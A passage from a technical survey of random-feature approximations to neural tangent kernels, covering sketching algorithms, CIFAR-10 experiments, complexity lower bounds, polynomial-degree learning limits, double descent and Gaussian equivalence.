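where s is the statistical dimension at the stopping time and c is a constant. They proved that the resulting predictor attains the best rate, n^(−2r/(2r+γ)), without knowing r or γ. The target must lie in the kernel space, and the noise variance must be known or estimated.

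In the worst case s is about √n, and the rule selects √n log n features, as in Rudi and Rosasco's theorem. For smoother targets it can select more than necessary. For example, with r = 1 and γ = 1/2, s grows like n^(1/5), so D grows like n^(4/5), although n^(3/5) features are enough. In experiments with a Gaussian kernel, on synthetic data and on measurements of concrete strength, the rule was more stable than its predecessor, which often stopped too early. It typically selected about d√n features, beyond which the test error levelled off.

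The rule carries over to networks with one hidden layer in which gradient descent trains all the weights. The features are the gradients of the network at its random initialization, and D becomes the width. If the network is wide enough to stay in the kernel regime, the selected width and stopping time again attain the best rate. The theorem requires an activation with bounded first and second derivatives, which excludes ReLU. It also replaces log n in the condition on D with log⁸n, and this larger factor makes the guarantee for networks purely asymptotic unless c is very small. Since neither D nor s can exceed n, the condition with c = 1 cannot hold for realistic datasets of fewer than about 2 × 10¹¹ examples.

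## Random features for the tangent kernel of deep networks

Frozen ReLU layers provide features for the NNGP kernel. When training changes all the weights, a very wide network in the kernel regime follows the NTK instead, and the recursion for the NTK contains a product at every layer:

K_l = K_{l−1} · κ₀(Σ_{l−1}) + Σ_l.

We can get features for a sum of two kernels by concatenating their feature lists, and for a product by multiplying each entry of one list by each entry of the other. Suppose m random step units approximate κ₀ at each layer and m random ReLU units approximate Σ_l. If K_{l−1} has N features, then K_l has mN + m. With m = 1,000 and inputs of 1,000 coordinates, this gives about a million features for one hidden layer, a billion for two and a trillion for three.

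Multiplying the two lists entry by entry would keep them short, but the variance would grow exponentially with depth. For identical inputs, the product of the squares of L independent normalised step units is 2ᴸ with probability 2⁻ᴸ and zero otherwise, so its variance is 2ᴸ − 1. Zandieh and colleagues avoid both problems by using the polynomial sketches of Ahle and colleagues to compress the features after every multiplication.

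### Sketching the kernel layer by layer

The algorithm carries two vectors per input from layer to layer. The inner products of the vectors φ_l approximate Σ_l, and those of the vectors ψ_l approximate K_l. Both start as random projections of x/‖x‖. Layer l then takes four steps:

1. Cut off the power series of κ₁ at some degree. Sketch each power of φ_{l−1} up to that degree, multiply the sketch of degree k by the square root of the k-th coefficient, and join the results. A random projection shortens the joined vector to φ_l.
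2. Do the same with the series of κ₀, which gives a vector χ_l for κ₀(Σ_{l−1}).
3. Sketch the products of the entries of ψ_{l−1} with those of χ_l, without computing each product.
4. Append φ_l to the result and shorten it again, which gives ψ_l.

After the last layer, a Gaussian projection shortens ψ_L to its final size, and multiplying by ‖x‖ restores the input's length.

Zandieh and colleagues proved that for two or more hidden layers, the estimate for a given pair of inputs is within a factor 1 ± ε of the NTK with probability at least 1 − δ. The final list needs only on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² numbers, whatever the depth and input dimension. Up to logarithms, computing it takes time

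L¹¹/ε^6.7 + (L³/ε²) · (number of nonzero coordinates of x).

The theorem excludes a single hidden layer because K₁ crosses zero between t = −0.8, where it is about −0.14, and t = 0, where it is positive. At that crossing, no estimate with random error can have a small relative error. With two hidden layers, the kernel never falls below about 0.26.

The step units account for most of the computation. Near t = 1, κ₀(1 − s) ≈ 1 − √(2s)/π, so an error of 0.0001 in Σ_{l−1} can become an error of 0.0045 in κ₀. To keep the error in κ₀ at order ε/L, the vectors φ_l must approximate Σ_l to within order ε²/L². The same square root makes the series of κ₀ converge slowly. For L = 3 and ε = 0.1, the proof uses terms up to degree 778 for κ₁ and up to degree 16,201 for κ₀. The first term of the running time is then about 10¹² operations per input, so the theorem is more useful for showing how the running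 time grows than for predicting it in practice.

### Random units in place of the series

A second algorithm by Zandieh and colleagues replaces the two truncated series with random units. The vectors φ_l are the hidden layers of an ordinary random ReLU network. At each layer, step units with their own weights produce χ_l. The algorithm sketches the products of χ_l with ψ_{l−1} as before.

The guarantee is again a relative error of at most ε for a given pair of inputs. Ignoring logarithms, this requires L²/ε² step units and sketches of size L²/ε², but L⁶/ε⁴ ReLU units per layer. The ReLU width is L⁶/ε⁴ because Daniely and colleagues' bound for random ReLU networks requires a width of order L²/η² for an error of η, and the square root in κ₀ means that η must be ε²/L².

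### The gradients of a finite network

A more obvious way to get features for the NTK is to draw a finite random network and use its gradient ∇f(x) as the feature vector, since the inner products of these gradients approach the NTK as the width grows. This method needs no sketches or power series, and any software that trains networks already computes gradients.

The drawback is that there are as many features as weights. According to Zandieh and colleagues, a theorem by Arora and colleagues guarantees an error of ε at a width of order L⁶/ε⁴. Each hidden matrix then has on the order of L¹²/ε⁸ entries. The table lists sizes sufficient for the guarantees at L = 3 and ε = 0.1, omitting constants and logarithms. Smaller sizes may also work.

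| Features | Order of the number of features | At L = 3, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients of a random network | L¹³/ε⁸ | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| ReLU and step units with sketches | L⁶/ε⁴ | 7.3 million |
| Truncated series with sketches | 1/ε² | 100 |

These counts exaggerate the differences, because a final random projection could shorten any of the lists to order 1/ε². Computing time is a better comparison. By these bounds, the random-unit algorithm saves features but not time, because it still multiplies by square matrices of size L⁶/ε⁴, which takes as many operations as there are gradient features. The truncated series does save time. At L = 3 and ε = 0.1, it reduces the part of the running time that depends on the input by a factor of L³/ε² = 2,700, and the rest by a factor of about 180.

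Gradients also contain randomness that is unnecessary for estimating the NTK. With one hidden layer of D units, the gradient with respect to the hidden weights includes the output weights wⱼ as factors. For two identical inputs of unit length, the estimate of tκ₀(t) from these gradients has variance 5/D. Using step units multiplied by the input gives the same mean with variance 1/D, because this estimate omits the random factor wⱼ².

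### A spectral guarantee for one hidden layer

Small relative errors at single pairs do not ensure a spectral approximation of the Gram matrix. For that, Zandieh and colleagues have a theorem that covers only one hidden layer. With inputs of length at most 1, it needs

- on the order of n/(λε²) step units,
- on the order of (d/ε²) · min(rank(X)², ‖X‖²/λ) ReLU units, where X is the d-by-n matrix of inputs and ‖X‖² is the largest eigenvalue of XXᵀ,
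- and a sketch of size n/((1 + λ)ε²),

all up to logarithms. If the inputs have unit length and are spread evenly over all directions, ‖X‖² is about n/d, and the number of ReLU units is also of order n/(λε²). This is the same order as for plain Fourier features.

The ReLU units need a small change, so Zandieh and colleagues draw each weight vector from a distribution that favours long vectors, then scale it to unit length. Because scaling keeps only the direction, this gives the same bounded features as scaling ordinary Gaussian vectors. Extending the proof to deeper networks would require that if one Gram matrix is at least as large as another in every direction, it remains so after the ReLU kernel is applied to both. They point out that this is not true in general.

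### Convolutional networks and CIFAR-10

Sketches are most useful for convolutional networks, whose exact NTK, the CNTK, is very slow to compute. For each pair of images, the recursion compares every pixel of one image with every pixel of the other at every layer. CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32, so each layer requires about a million pixel comparisons per pair, and the dataset's 60,000 images form 1.8 billion pairs of images.

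Zandieh and colleagues instead keep one pair of feature vectors for each pixel of a single image. At each layer, they apply the steps above to these vectors and then join the vectors of neighbouring pixels, as a convolution does. The time per image is proportional to the number of pixels, and the relative-error guarantee also holds for ReLU networks that average over all positions before the output.

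They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a convolutional network of depth 3, fitting a ridge regression to the features. The accuracies for the exact kernel and the trained network come from earlier work by Arora and colleagues.

| Method | Features | Test accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNTK sketch | 4,096 | 67.58% | 780 s |
| CNTK sketch | 8,192 | 70.46% | 1,870 s |
| CNTK sketch | 16,384 | 72.06% | 5,160 s |
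| Gradient features | 9,328 | 62.49% | 300 s |
| Gradient features | 17,040 | 62.57% | 360 s |
| Gradient features | 42,816 | 65.21% | 580 s |
| Exact CNTK | – | 70.47% | over 1,000,000 s |
| Trained convolutional network | – | 63.81% | – |

Zandieh and colleagues report a speed-up of at least 150-fold, based on comparing the exact kernel with the largest sketch. The sketch with 8,192 features already matches the exact kernel's accuracy and is more than 500 times faster. Zandieh and colleagues suspect the largest sketch did better than the exact kernel because the approximation acts as additional regularisation. Differences from the setup of Arora and colleagues may also have contributed. Gradient features were less accurate even with ten times as many features, although the gap is narrower at equal computing time.

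Image classifiers pretrained on larger datasets now exceed 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, far above any kernel in the table, and even in 2021 a trained network with 63.81% was a weak baseline. The experiment still establishes that a small number of features can reproduce the performance of this kernel.

For fully connected networks, the results are mixed. On MNIST, with one hidden layer, the random units were slightly more accurate than the truncated series, and gradient features were the least accurate. Zandieh and colleagues also ran regressions on four large datasets, with 8,192 features for each approximate method. The table gives each method's mean squared error and time.

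| Dataset | Examples | Exact NTK | Fourier features | Random units | Truncated series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MillionSongs | 467,315 | out of memory | 109.5, 231 s | 94.3, 95 s | 92.8, 36 s |
| WorkLoads | 179,585 | out of memory | 40,340, 53 s | 35,540, 36 s | 35,380, 28 s |
| CT | 53,500 | 30.5, 72 s | 48.2, 15 s | 46.9, 2 s | 46.5, 19 s |
| Protein | 39,617 | 20.2, 77 s | 19.7, 12 s | 20.5, 4 s | 21.2, 15 s |

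The approximations made the NTK usable on the two largest datasets, where they also outperformed Fourier features. On CT, however, their errors were about 50% higher than the exact kernel's, so 8,192 features were too few there.

### One polynomial for the whole network

For fully connected networks, one can approximate the whole kernel directly instead of going through the layers. On unit vectors, K_L is a function of t alone, and its power series has no negative coefficients, so one can fit a single polynomial to it and sketch that polynomial. Zandieh and colleagues found that a polynomial of degree 8 closely fits the NTK with three hidden layers. The exponential growth in the number of features therefore comes from building them layer by layer. This method does not work for a convolutional NTK, because that kernel depends on many inner products between patches.

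Han, Zandieh and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Neural Kernel Embeddings for General Activations*, turned the shortcut into a theorem for networks of any depth. They approximate the dual activation κ by a polynomial of degree q with nonnegative coefficients and insert it into the recursion. The resulting polynomial for K_L has degree qᴸ. A sketch of this polynomial gives a spectral approximation of the NTK's Gram matrix with a number of features of order

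(s_λ/ε²) · (a polynomial in qᴸ and log n).

This bound depends on the statistical dimension s_λ, which is much better than the n/λ in the earlier theorem, but it grows exponentially with the depth.

The theorem assumes that the kernel is homogeneous, meaning that a single layer has the normalised kernel ‖x‖‖x′‖κ(t), so the lengths of x and x′ factor out at every layer. It also assumes that polynomials of moderate degree q approximate κ and its derivative with errors much smaller than 1/n. ReLU satisfies the first assumption but not the second, because the terms of κ₀ above degree q add up to order 1/√q. Truncating the series with an error of 1/n therefore requires a degree of order n².

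Han and colleagues' main example, the normalised Gaussian kernel ‖x‖‖x′‖exp(t − 1), satisfies both, and q of order log n is enough for it. No activation can have this kernel, although they describe the corresponding activation as unknown. If multiplying an input by c > 0 always multiplies the kernel by c, then σ(cz) = cσ(z) for almost every z. Such a function is linear on each side of zero, and its dual is a combination of t and the ReLU kernel κ₁, which exp(t − 1) is not. The normalised Gaussian kernel is still a valid kernel, and the recursion defines an "NTK" for it, but the kernel does not describe a network of ordinary units.

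Homogeneity is unnecessary if all inputs have unit length and the activation is normalised, because the kernel then depends only on t. In that case, the theorem also applies to smooth activations whose duals have rapidly converging series.

### Activations that are not homogeneous

For inputs of different lengths and other activations, Han and colleagues first approximate the activation itself by a polynomial. The kernel of a polynomial activation of degree q has the form

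k(x, x′) = Σ r_k(‖x‖) r_k(‖x′‖) tᵏ, with k from 0 to q,

where each r_k is a polynomial in the length. Take σ(z) = z + z³, for which r₁(s) = s + 3s³, r₃(s) = √6 s³ and the other two are zero. For two identical inputs of length 1, the cubic term contributes 6 of the total 22, or 27%. For length 0.1 it contributes less than 0.1%, because short inputs stay where the activation is almost linear. Each term is still a product of one function of x and one of x′, so a sketch of degree k multiplied by r_k(‖x‖) gives its features.

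The error depends on how smooth the activation is. If σ has k derivatives whose size is bounded for Gaussian inputs, truncating its Hermite series at degree q leaves an error in the kernel of order q^(−(k−1)/2). For ReLU and inputs of unit length, Han and colleagues prove a bound of √(2/q), which requires degree 200 to guarantee an error of at most 0.1. This bound is very loose, since a few low-degree terms make up nearly all of the ReLU kernel.

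Computing the NTK also requires the dual of σ′, which on the unit sphere is κ′. Han and colleagues proved that, for inputs of any length, one can find it by differentiating the dual activation with respect to the cosine and dividing by ‖x‖‖x′‖. Software can do this automatically, even when the dual activation is known but σ is not. They used this to obtain the NTK for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in Transformers.

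Han and colleagues tested six activations on 1,000 random inputs in 256 dimensions. The Hermite approximation was more accurate than averaging over random units for all six, and it worked best for smooth activations such as the sine.

The CIFAR-10 experiment used a five-layer convolutional network and up to 16,384 features. ReLU features reached 75.56% accuracy, and features for a rescaled normalised Gaussian kernel reached 78.13% in the same time. The sketch took about 1.4 GPU hours and the exact kernel about 151, a 106-fold speed-up. However, the exact kernel was more accurate, at 86–87%. When it was computed on only 20,000 images, its accuracy fell to about 77% and its time to 16.8 GPU hours, so the sketch was 12 times faster at similar accuracy.

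### The tangent kernel of one particular network

Some applications use the tangent kernel of a specific finite network, often after training. This empirical NTK differs from one network to the next and changes during training, so sketches of the infinite-width kernel do not approximate it. It is also larger, because a classifier with O outputs has an O-by-O matrix for every pair of inputs. For CIFAR-10, the full kernel matrix takes up over 1.8 terabytes.

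Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2023), in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, replace each of these matrices with a single number. They add up the network's outputs, divide by √O, and take the inner product of the gradients of this scaled sum at the two inputs. This reduces the memory by a factor of O², which is 100 for CIFAR-10. For a randomly initialised ReLU network of width D, they prove that the relative error is of order 1/√D. The proof does not cover trained networks, but in regressions on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images the predictions from the two kernels became more similar as training went on. The method still needs a table of n² entries, which random features avoid.

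### Whether exact computation has to be slow

All the exact methods above compute n² kernel values. Iterative solvers for ridge regression need only products of the Gram matrix with vectors, not the individual values. If these products took far fewer than n² operations, large exact regressions might be feasible without random features.

In *Algorithms and Hardness for Linear Algebra on Geometric Graphs*, Alman, Chu and colleagues (2020) studied when this is possible for kernels that depend only on the distance between inputs. They considered dimensions of order log n and extremely small errors, such as 2^(−(log₂ n)²), which is about 10⁻¹²⁰ for a million points. If a polynomial of degree much lower than log n approximates the kernel this closely, it has few monomials in so few dimensions, so its exact feature lists are short and a product takes barely more than n operations. For other kernels,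 they proved that a product takes nearly n² operations if the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) is true.

SETH concerns k-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of clauses with at most k variables each can be satisfied. It says that for large k, no algorithm is substantially faster than trying all 2ᴺ assignments of N variables. Others had already shown that, if SETH holds, finding the closest pair among n binary vectors takes nearly n² operations. Alman and colleagues showed how to solve that problem using fast multiplication by the kernel's Gram matrix. Multiplying the matrix by a vector of ones and adding up the entries of the result gives the sum of all kernel values, which depends only on how many pairs lie at each distance. Repeating this with rescaled points gives a system of linear equations for these counts, whose solution gives the smallest distance.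 Alman and colleagues applied the result to tκ₀(t), the part of the one-hidden-layer ReLU NTK that comes from the hidden weights.

SETH turned out to be false. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that for every fixed k, an algorithm solves k-SAT in time 2^(O(N log log N/√log N)), times a polynomial in the size of the formula. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) separately refutes the exponential time hypothesis, which SETH implies. The lower bound for kernel products relied on SETH, so it is no longer supported. But the refutation does not make the consequences of SETH false, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow stresses in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. One could also try to base the bound on a weaker assumption that the failure of SETH does not refute, such as the orthogonal vectors conjecture, which says that finding two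 perpendicular vectors among n binary ones takes nearly n² operations. Such assumptions are less secure than they seemed, however, because Virginia Vassilevska Williams's *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, also from October 2026, refuted two other standard hypotheses of the field.

The new k-SAT algorithm does not provide a faster way to multiply by an NTK matrix, and it has no practical use for k-SAT either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. Even when SETH seemed secure, the lower bound did not apply to approximations with errors of a few per cent, and random features aim only for that accuracy. The reason to approximate the NTK is that the known exact methods take a lot of computation, not that faster ones have been proved impossible.

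## Learning by polynomial degree in high dimension

Kernel regression on uniformly random points of the sphere in d dimensions learns low-degree polynomials first. If the number of examples n is well above dᵏ but well below dᵏ⁺¹, it can recover the target's components of degree up to k and almost nothing of higher degree. When random features replace the exact kernel, the number of features D limits the degree in the same kind of way.

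### A limit from counting

By the representer theorem, the fitted function is a linear combination of the n functions κ(x·xᵢ), so it lies in a space of at most n dimensions. There are N(d, k) orthonormal harmonics of degree k, and their projections onto this space have a total variance of at most n, or n/N(d, k) per harmonic on average. Because the inputs are uniformly random, this bound also holds in expectation for any fixed target of degree k. Even the best function in the space therefore explains, in expectation, at most a fraction n/N(d, k) of the target's variance.

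In 100 dimensions there are 171,600 cubic harmonics. With 10,000 examples, no dot-product kernel can explain more than 5.8% of one of them on average. For the 5,049 quadratic harmonics the bound exceeds 100%, so it doesn't limit how well a kernel can learn them.

*Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) proves a lower bound on the test error of kernel ridge regression for targets that mix several degrees. If the number of samples n is at most d^(ℓ+1−δ), with d the input dimension and δ > 0 fixed, then for large d the error is at least about that of the best polynomial of degree ℓ. The result covers every rotation-invariant kernel, including the NTKs of multilayer networks.

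### How much of each degree is learned

Counting gives only a lower bound on the error. To find the error itself, Karkada and colleagues use a formula that several groups derived independently. It starts from the kernel's eigenvalues μᵢ under the input distribution, listed with repetitions, and a threshold ρ that solves

Σ μᵢ/(μᵢ + ρ) + λ/ρ = n.

On average, ridge regression multiplies the target's coefficient cᵢ along the i-th eigenfunction by μᵢ/(μᵢ + ρ), the learned fraction. The expected squared error on new labels with noise variance σ_y² is

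n/(n − Σ (μᵢ/(μᵢ + ρ))²) · [Σ (ρ/(μᵢ + ρ))² cᵢ² + σ_y²].

The bracket adds the unlearned part of the target to the noise. The factor in front of it is at least 1 and accounts for the extra error from fitting both in the training labels. The derivation treats the eigenfunctions as independent Gaussian variables, which they are not, but simulations agree closely with the formula even for moderate n.

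Without a ridge, the learned fractions add up to exactly n. For the kernel exp(t − 1) with 100 dimensions and 10,000 examples, ρ is about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Each quadratic harmonic has a learned fraction of 0.75, and together they account for 3,763 of the 10,000. The cubic harmonics account for 4,697, but there are so many that each has a learned fraction of only 0.027. The table gives the resulting test error for noiseless targets of a single degree, relative to the target's variance.

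| Examples | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.92 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | below 0.001 | 0.09 | 1.36 |
| 100,000 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.55 |
| 1,000,000 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.004 |

So 10,000 examples suffice for degree 2 but not for degree 3. An error above 1 is worse than always predicting zero. It arises because the regression fits the cubic labels exactly at the training inputs, and these labels act almost like noise for the kernel method.

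Fitting the labels exactly does so little harm because the kernel's high-degree terms act much like a ridge penalty, as in Liang and Tran-Bach's compressed networks. In this example, the terms of degree 3 and above add 0.078 to the diagonal of the Gram matrix and change little else.

Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods*, proved that kernel regression learns the leading eigenfunctions almost perfectly and the others hardly at all if n lies in a wide gap in the spectrum. To learn the degrees up to k and no others, n must be far above R/μ_k and far below R/μ_{k+1}, where R is the sum of all eigenvalues of degree above k. For exp(t − 1) and k = 2, these bounds are about 2,100 and 223,000. The theorem holds for any ridge penalty from zero up to some limit, and no other kernel method does better asymptotically. The theorem requires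 the leading eigenfunctions to take values of comparable size at most inputs, which rules out eigenfunctions concentrated on a few rare inputs. Low-degree polynomials on the sphere and on the corners of a cube meet this condition.

### A finite number of features

A model with D random hidden units and adjustable output weights can produce only functions in a space of at most D dimensions. If the distribution of the hidden weights is rotation-invariant, the same counting argument shows that the model can fit, in expectation, at most a fraction D/N(d, k) of a degree-k target, however many examples there are. Ghorbani and colleagues proved that, with D at most d^(ℓ+1−δ) and unlimited data, random features fit at most the part of the target of degree at most ℓ.

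They also studied a linearised network, which keeps only the first-order effect of changing the hidden weights. Its features are the products xᵢσ′(ωⱼ·x), so D units have Dd adjustable parameters. Under mild conditions on the activation, such a network with far fewer than d^(ℓ+1) units fits polynomials of degree at most ℓ + 1. This limit is one degree higher than for random features with the same number of units, but the same as for random features with the same number of parameters.

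These limits appeared in simulations with noiseless labels and shifted ReLU units in up to 100 dimensions. Random features did no better than a constant prediction on a sum of squared coordinates, half of them with a minus sign. The linearised network learned this function but failed on a sum of cubic polynomials, each in a single coordinate. Both functions are simple enough that a network with a number of units proportional to d can approximate them if its hidden weights point along the coordinate axes.

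When both n and D are finite, the smaller one limits the polynomial degree the model can learn. Mei and colleagues proved that if one is far smaller than the other, the test error is asymptotically the same as if the larger one were infinite. In 100 dimensions, 10,000 examples with 1,000 features allow the model to learn linear functions but not quadratic ones. With 100,000 features, the model can also learn most of the quadratic part from the same examples, and further features bring no significant improvement. A million examples with 10,000 features are still not enough to learn cubic functions.

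This does not contradict Rudi and Rosasco's result that about √n features are enough, because their result applies to a fixed target in the kernel space, whereas the norm of a quadratic harmonic here grows in proportion to d.

The threshold equation also gives the error of a model with D random features trained on unlimited data. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) finds this error by replacing n with D and setting λ = 0. A target along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue μ then has relative error e = ρ/(μ + ρ). With the kernel exp(t − 1) and 10,000 features in 100 dimensions, e is 0.3% for linear targets, 25% for quadratic and 97% for cubic.

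Oliveira and Paquette then train an infinitely wide random-feature network on the predictions of the narrow one, without access to the true labels. The narrow network shrinks the target by a factor of 1 − e, which contributes e² to its error, and adds spurious components along many other eigenfunctions, which contribute e(1 − e). Most of the spurious components have small eigenvalues, and gradient descent in the wide network fits those last, so stopping early leaves most of them out. For the linear target, the wide network's error is about 0.002%, compared with 0.3% for the narrow one. With more training, the wide network eventually reproduces the narrow one, including its errors. In their formulas, no stopping time brings the error below e². They prove that a suitable stopping time achieves an error of order e² for any single harmonic that the activation can produce. For ReLU units, the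 conclusion assumes that the features behave like Gaussian ones.

### The error peak when D is near n

When n and D are similar in size and there is little or no ridge penalty, the test error can be much larger than with either fewer or more features. In simulations, Ghorbani and colleagues found a peak in test error where the number of examples was close to the number of parameters, which is D for random features and Dd for the linearised network.

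A simplified case of the error formula explains the peak. Suppose the kernel of the random features has D equal eigenvalues, and let λ tend to zero.

- If D < n, the threshold ρ tends to zero and every learned fraction is 1. The factor in front of the bracket is n/(n − D).
- If D > n, the fractions add up to n, so each equals n/D. The factor is D/(D − n).

Both expressions diverge as D approaches n. For n = 10,000, the factor is 2 with 5,000 features, 10 with 9,000 and 100 with 9,900. It then falls to 11 with 11,000 features, 2 with 20,000 and 1.1 with 100,000. The test error falls, rises and falls again as the model grows, a pattern known as double descent.

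The peak occurs because the system of equations for the weights is nearly singular. When D = n, typically only one set of weights fits all the labels, and some singular values of the feature matrix Z are so small that fitting even a little noise along the corresponding directions requires very large weights. When D is much larger than n, many sets of weights fit the labels, and the one with the smallest norm is moderate in size. The part of the target that the features cannot represent has the same effect as label noise, so a peak can occur even when the labels are noiseless.

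A ridge removes the divergence. Suppose each of the D eigenvalues is 1/D, so that k(x, x) averages 1. At D = n, the threshold equation becomes u² = λ(1 + u), with u = nρ. A ridge of 0.01 reduces the factor from infinity to 5.5, a ridge of 0.1 to 2.1, and a ridge of 1 to 1.2. Larger ridges also reduce the fraction of the signal that is learned, which is 90%, 73% and 38% in these three cases. If the noise variance is a tenth of the signal variance, λ = 0.1 gives the lowest test error, 0.37 times the signal variance, including the noise in the new labels.

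The exact kernel in the earlier table has no explicit ridge, but its high-degree terms act as a ridge, so its factor is between 1.2 and 1.4 at all four sample sizes.

### Gaussian equivalence

Real random features do not have equal eigenvalues, and their errors depend on the activation. When n and D are proportional to d, however, only three numbers describe the activation:

a₀ = κ(0),  a₁ = κ′(0),  a⋆ = κ(1) − κ(0) − κ′(0).

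In terms of the Hermite coefficients, these are b₀², b₁² and the sum of b_k² over k ≥ 2. For normalised ReLU they are 0.318, 0.5 and 0.182. If the labels are symmetric about zero, the constant a₀ often has no effect, so the other two numbers are enough.

This is again because the higher degrees, here from degree 2 on, act as a ridge. For two distinct inputs, they contribute only terms of order 1/d. Apart from a common mean, which changes a₀ slightly, these terms form a random matrix with eigenvalues of order √n/d, which tends to zero. The Gram matrix is therefore close to that of a linear kernel with a⋆ added to the diagonal.

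Gaussian noise can therefore stand in for the higher degrees of each feature:

σ(ω·x) ≈ b₀ + b₁ω·x + √a⋆ g,

where g is independent for each unit and each input. In general, Gaussian equivalence is the claim that training and test errors stay the same if Gaussian features with the same means and covariances, including their covariances with the target, replace the real ones. It is useful because exact formulas for the errors of Gaussian features are available.

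According to Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, earlier work had proved this equivalence for random features when n and D are proportional to d, and for ridge regression on the sphere when n and D grow like higher powers of d. In numerical studies, Gaussian formulas were accurate even for the features of trained networks and for real data.

### Where the equivalence fails

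Wen and colleagues let n and D grow in proportion to d², so that the model can learn quadratic functions. They found that Gaussian equivalence then fails if the target depends on only a few directions of the input and either the training loss or the test loss is not quadratic.

Two quadratic targets can both have mean 0 and variance 1 but different distributions. For Gaussian x, one such target is ((u·x)² − 1)/√2, where u is a fixed unit vector. It is positive only if |u·x| > 1, which has probability 32%. Another is a random combination of all squares and products of coordinates, which is nearly Gaussian by the central limit theorem and so is positive for about half of all inputs. A fitted model that captures part of the first target makes predictions with the same skewed distribution. Its squared error is the same as for Gaussian features because squared error depends only on means and covariances,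 but its rate of misclassified signs differs because that rate depends on the whole distribution.

This problem does not arise when n is proportional to d. The model then learns only the linear function u·x, which is itself Gaussian.

Wen and colleagues tested Gaussian equivalence using ReLU features with 50 dimensions and 1,250 examples. They trained with either the squared or the hinge loss and measured either the squared error or the misclassification rate, in all four combinations. One target depended on a single direction, and the other was a random polynomial with the same mean and the same variance at each degree. Gaussian equivalence predicts the same error for both targets. The predicted error was correct for the random polynomial in all four combinations, but for the single-direction target it was correct only when the training and test losses were both squared.

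They repair the theory by keeping the quadratic function of u·x unchanged and replacing only the rest of the features with Gaussian variables. A target that depends on several directions needs a few such non-Gaussian components. They prove that this conditional Gaussian model gives the correct training and test errors for a large class of losses and targets, and the standard methods for Gaussian features still apply to it. The proof covers Gaussian inputs and quadratic growth in d, and they expect the approach to extend to higher powers of d.

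### Rules and facts

The numbers a₁ and a⋆ also determine whether a kernel method can learn a rule and memorise exceptions at the same time. In the model of Farné and colleagues, n is proportional to d. A fraction ε of the training labels are random signs, called facts, and the rest follow a rule given by the sign of a linear function.

Let T be the table of inner products of the training inputs, and leave out the constant a₀. Ridge regression then has the weights

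α = (a₁T + (a⋆ + λ)I)⁻¹y.

At a new input, only the linear part of the kernel matters, so the prediction is a₁ Σ αᵢ x·xᵢ. This depends on a⋆ and λ only through their sum. At a training input xᵢ, the error is λαᵢ. Reducing λ and increasing a⋆ by the same amount therefore brings the model closer to all the training labels without changing its predictions at new inputs. The nonlinear part of the kernel helps fit each label at its own input without affecting predictions at other inputs.

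The best value of a⋆ + λ for learning the rule is a₁ times the ratio of noise to signal. A linear function can explain a fraction (2/π)(1 − ε)² of the variance of the labels, and the rest acts as noise, so

a⋆ + λ = a₁(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1).

For ε = 0.1, the right side is 0.94a₁. If a⋆ is smaller, the best ridge makes up the difference, and the model does not memorise all the facts. If a⋆ is larger, the model memorises every fact without a ridge but learns the rule less well than it could. The table uses the formulas of Farné and colleagues with ε = 0.1, n = 2.2d and the ridge that is best for learning the rule.

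| Kernel | a₁ | a⋆ | Best ridge | Facts misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, t | 1 | 0 | 0.94 | 24% |
| Units with the error function | 0.424 | 0.040 | 0.36 | 17% |
| Normalised ReLU units | 0.5 | 0.182 | 0.29 | 1.3% |
| exp(1.2(t − 1)) | 0.361 | 0.337 | 0.002 | 0% |

All four kernels misclassify 20.8% of new inputs, so a test on new inputs alone could not distinguish them. The best possible method misclassifies 20.1%.

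Finite width limits memorisation. Farné and colleagues found that random features can memorise all the facts only if D/d is large enough, whereas any nonlinear kernel can do so without a ridge penalty. As the width increased, the achievable combinations of the two errors improved and quickly approached the kernel's.

With the squared loss, the error of kernel regression on the rule falls like √(d/n), slower than the best possible rate of d/n. The constant in the √(d/n) rate does not depend on the kernel or the ridge. For ε = 0.1 and n = 100d, kernel regression misclassifies about 3% of new inputs. Numerical results suggest that the √(d/n) rate also holds for the hinge loss. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any neural network can reach the d/n rate and also memorise the facts.

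A test on photographs from CIFAR10 used cats and dogs as the two classes of the rule and randomly labelled pictures of cars as the facts. With Gaussian kernels, the best width again depended on whether the model had to memorise the facts. For the squared loss, the theory predicts that a range of widths should learn the rule equally well once the ridge is tuned, but this did not hold on the photographs.

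Farné and colleagues also trained convolutional networks on 6,144 such photographs, of which 1,228 had random labels (the facts). They froze the hidden layers and refitted the last layer with different ridge penalties. With random hidden layers, the penalty that worked best for new photographs left a substantial fraction of the facts misclassified. Training a two-layer network reduced the errors on both new photographs and facts, but some facts were still misclassified. With a trained four-layer network, the best penalty for new photographs also gave the correct label for every fact. The experiment does not show how training produces such features, or whether depth itself is responsible.

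### Predicting learning curves on image data

Real inputs are far from uniform on a sphere, and the degree of a polynomial alone no longer determines how many examples a kernel method needs to learn it. Karkada and colleagues predict the whole learning curve, the test error as a function of n, from the covariance of the inputs and a polynomial expansion of the target:

1. Compute the variances of the inputs along their principal directions.
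2. Expand the kernel in powers of the inner product on a sphere whose radius is the typical length of an input.
3. Combine these numbers into approximate eigenvalues, one for each product of Hermite polynomials.
4. Estimate the target's coefficients along these polynomials from labelled examples.
5. Insert the eigenvalues and coefficients into the threshold equation and the error formula.

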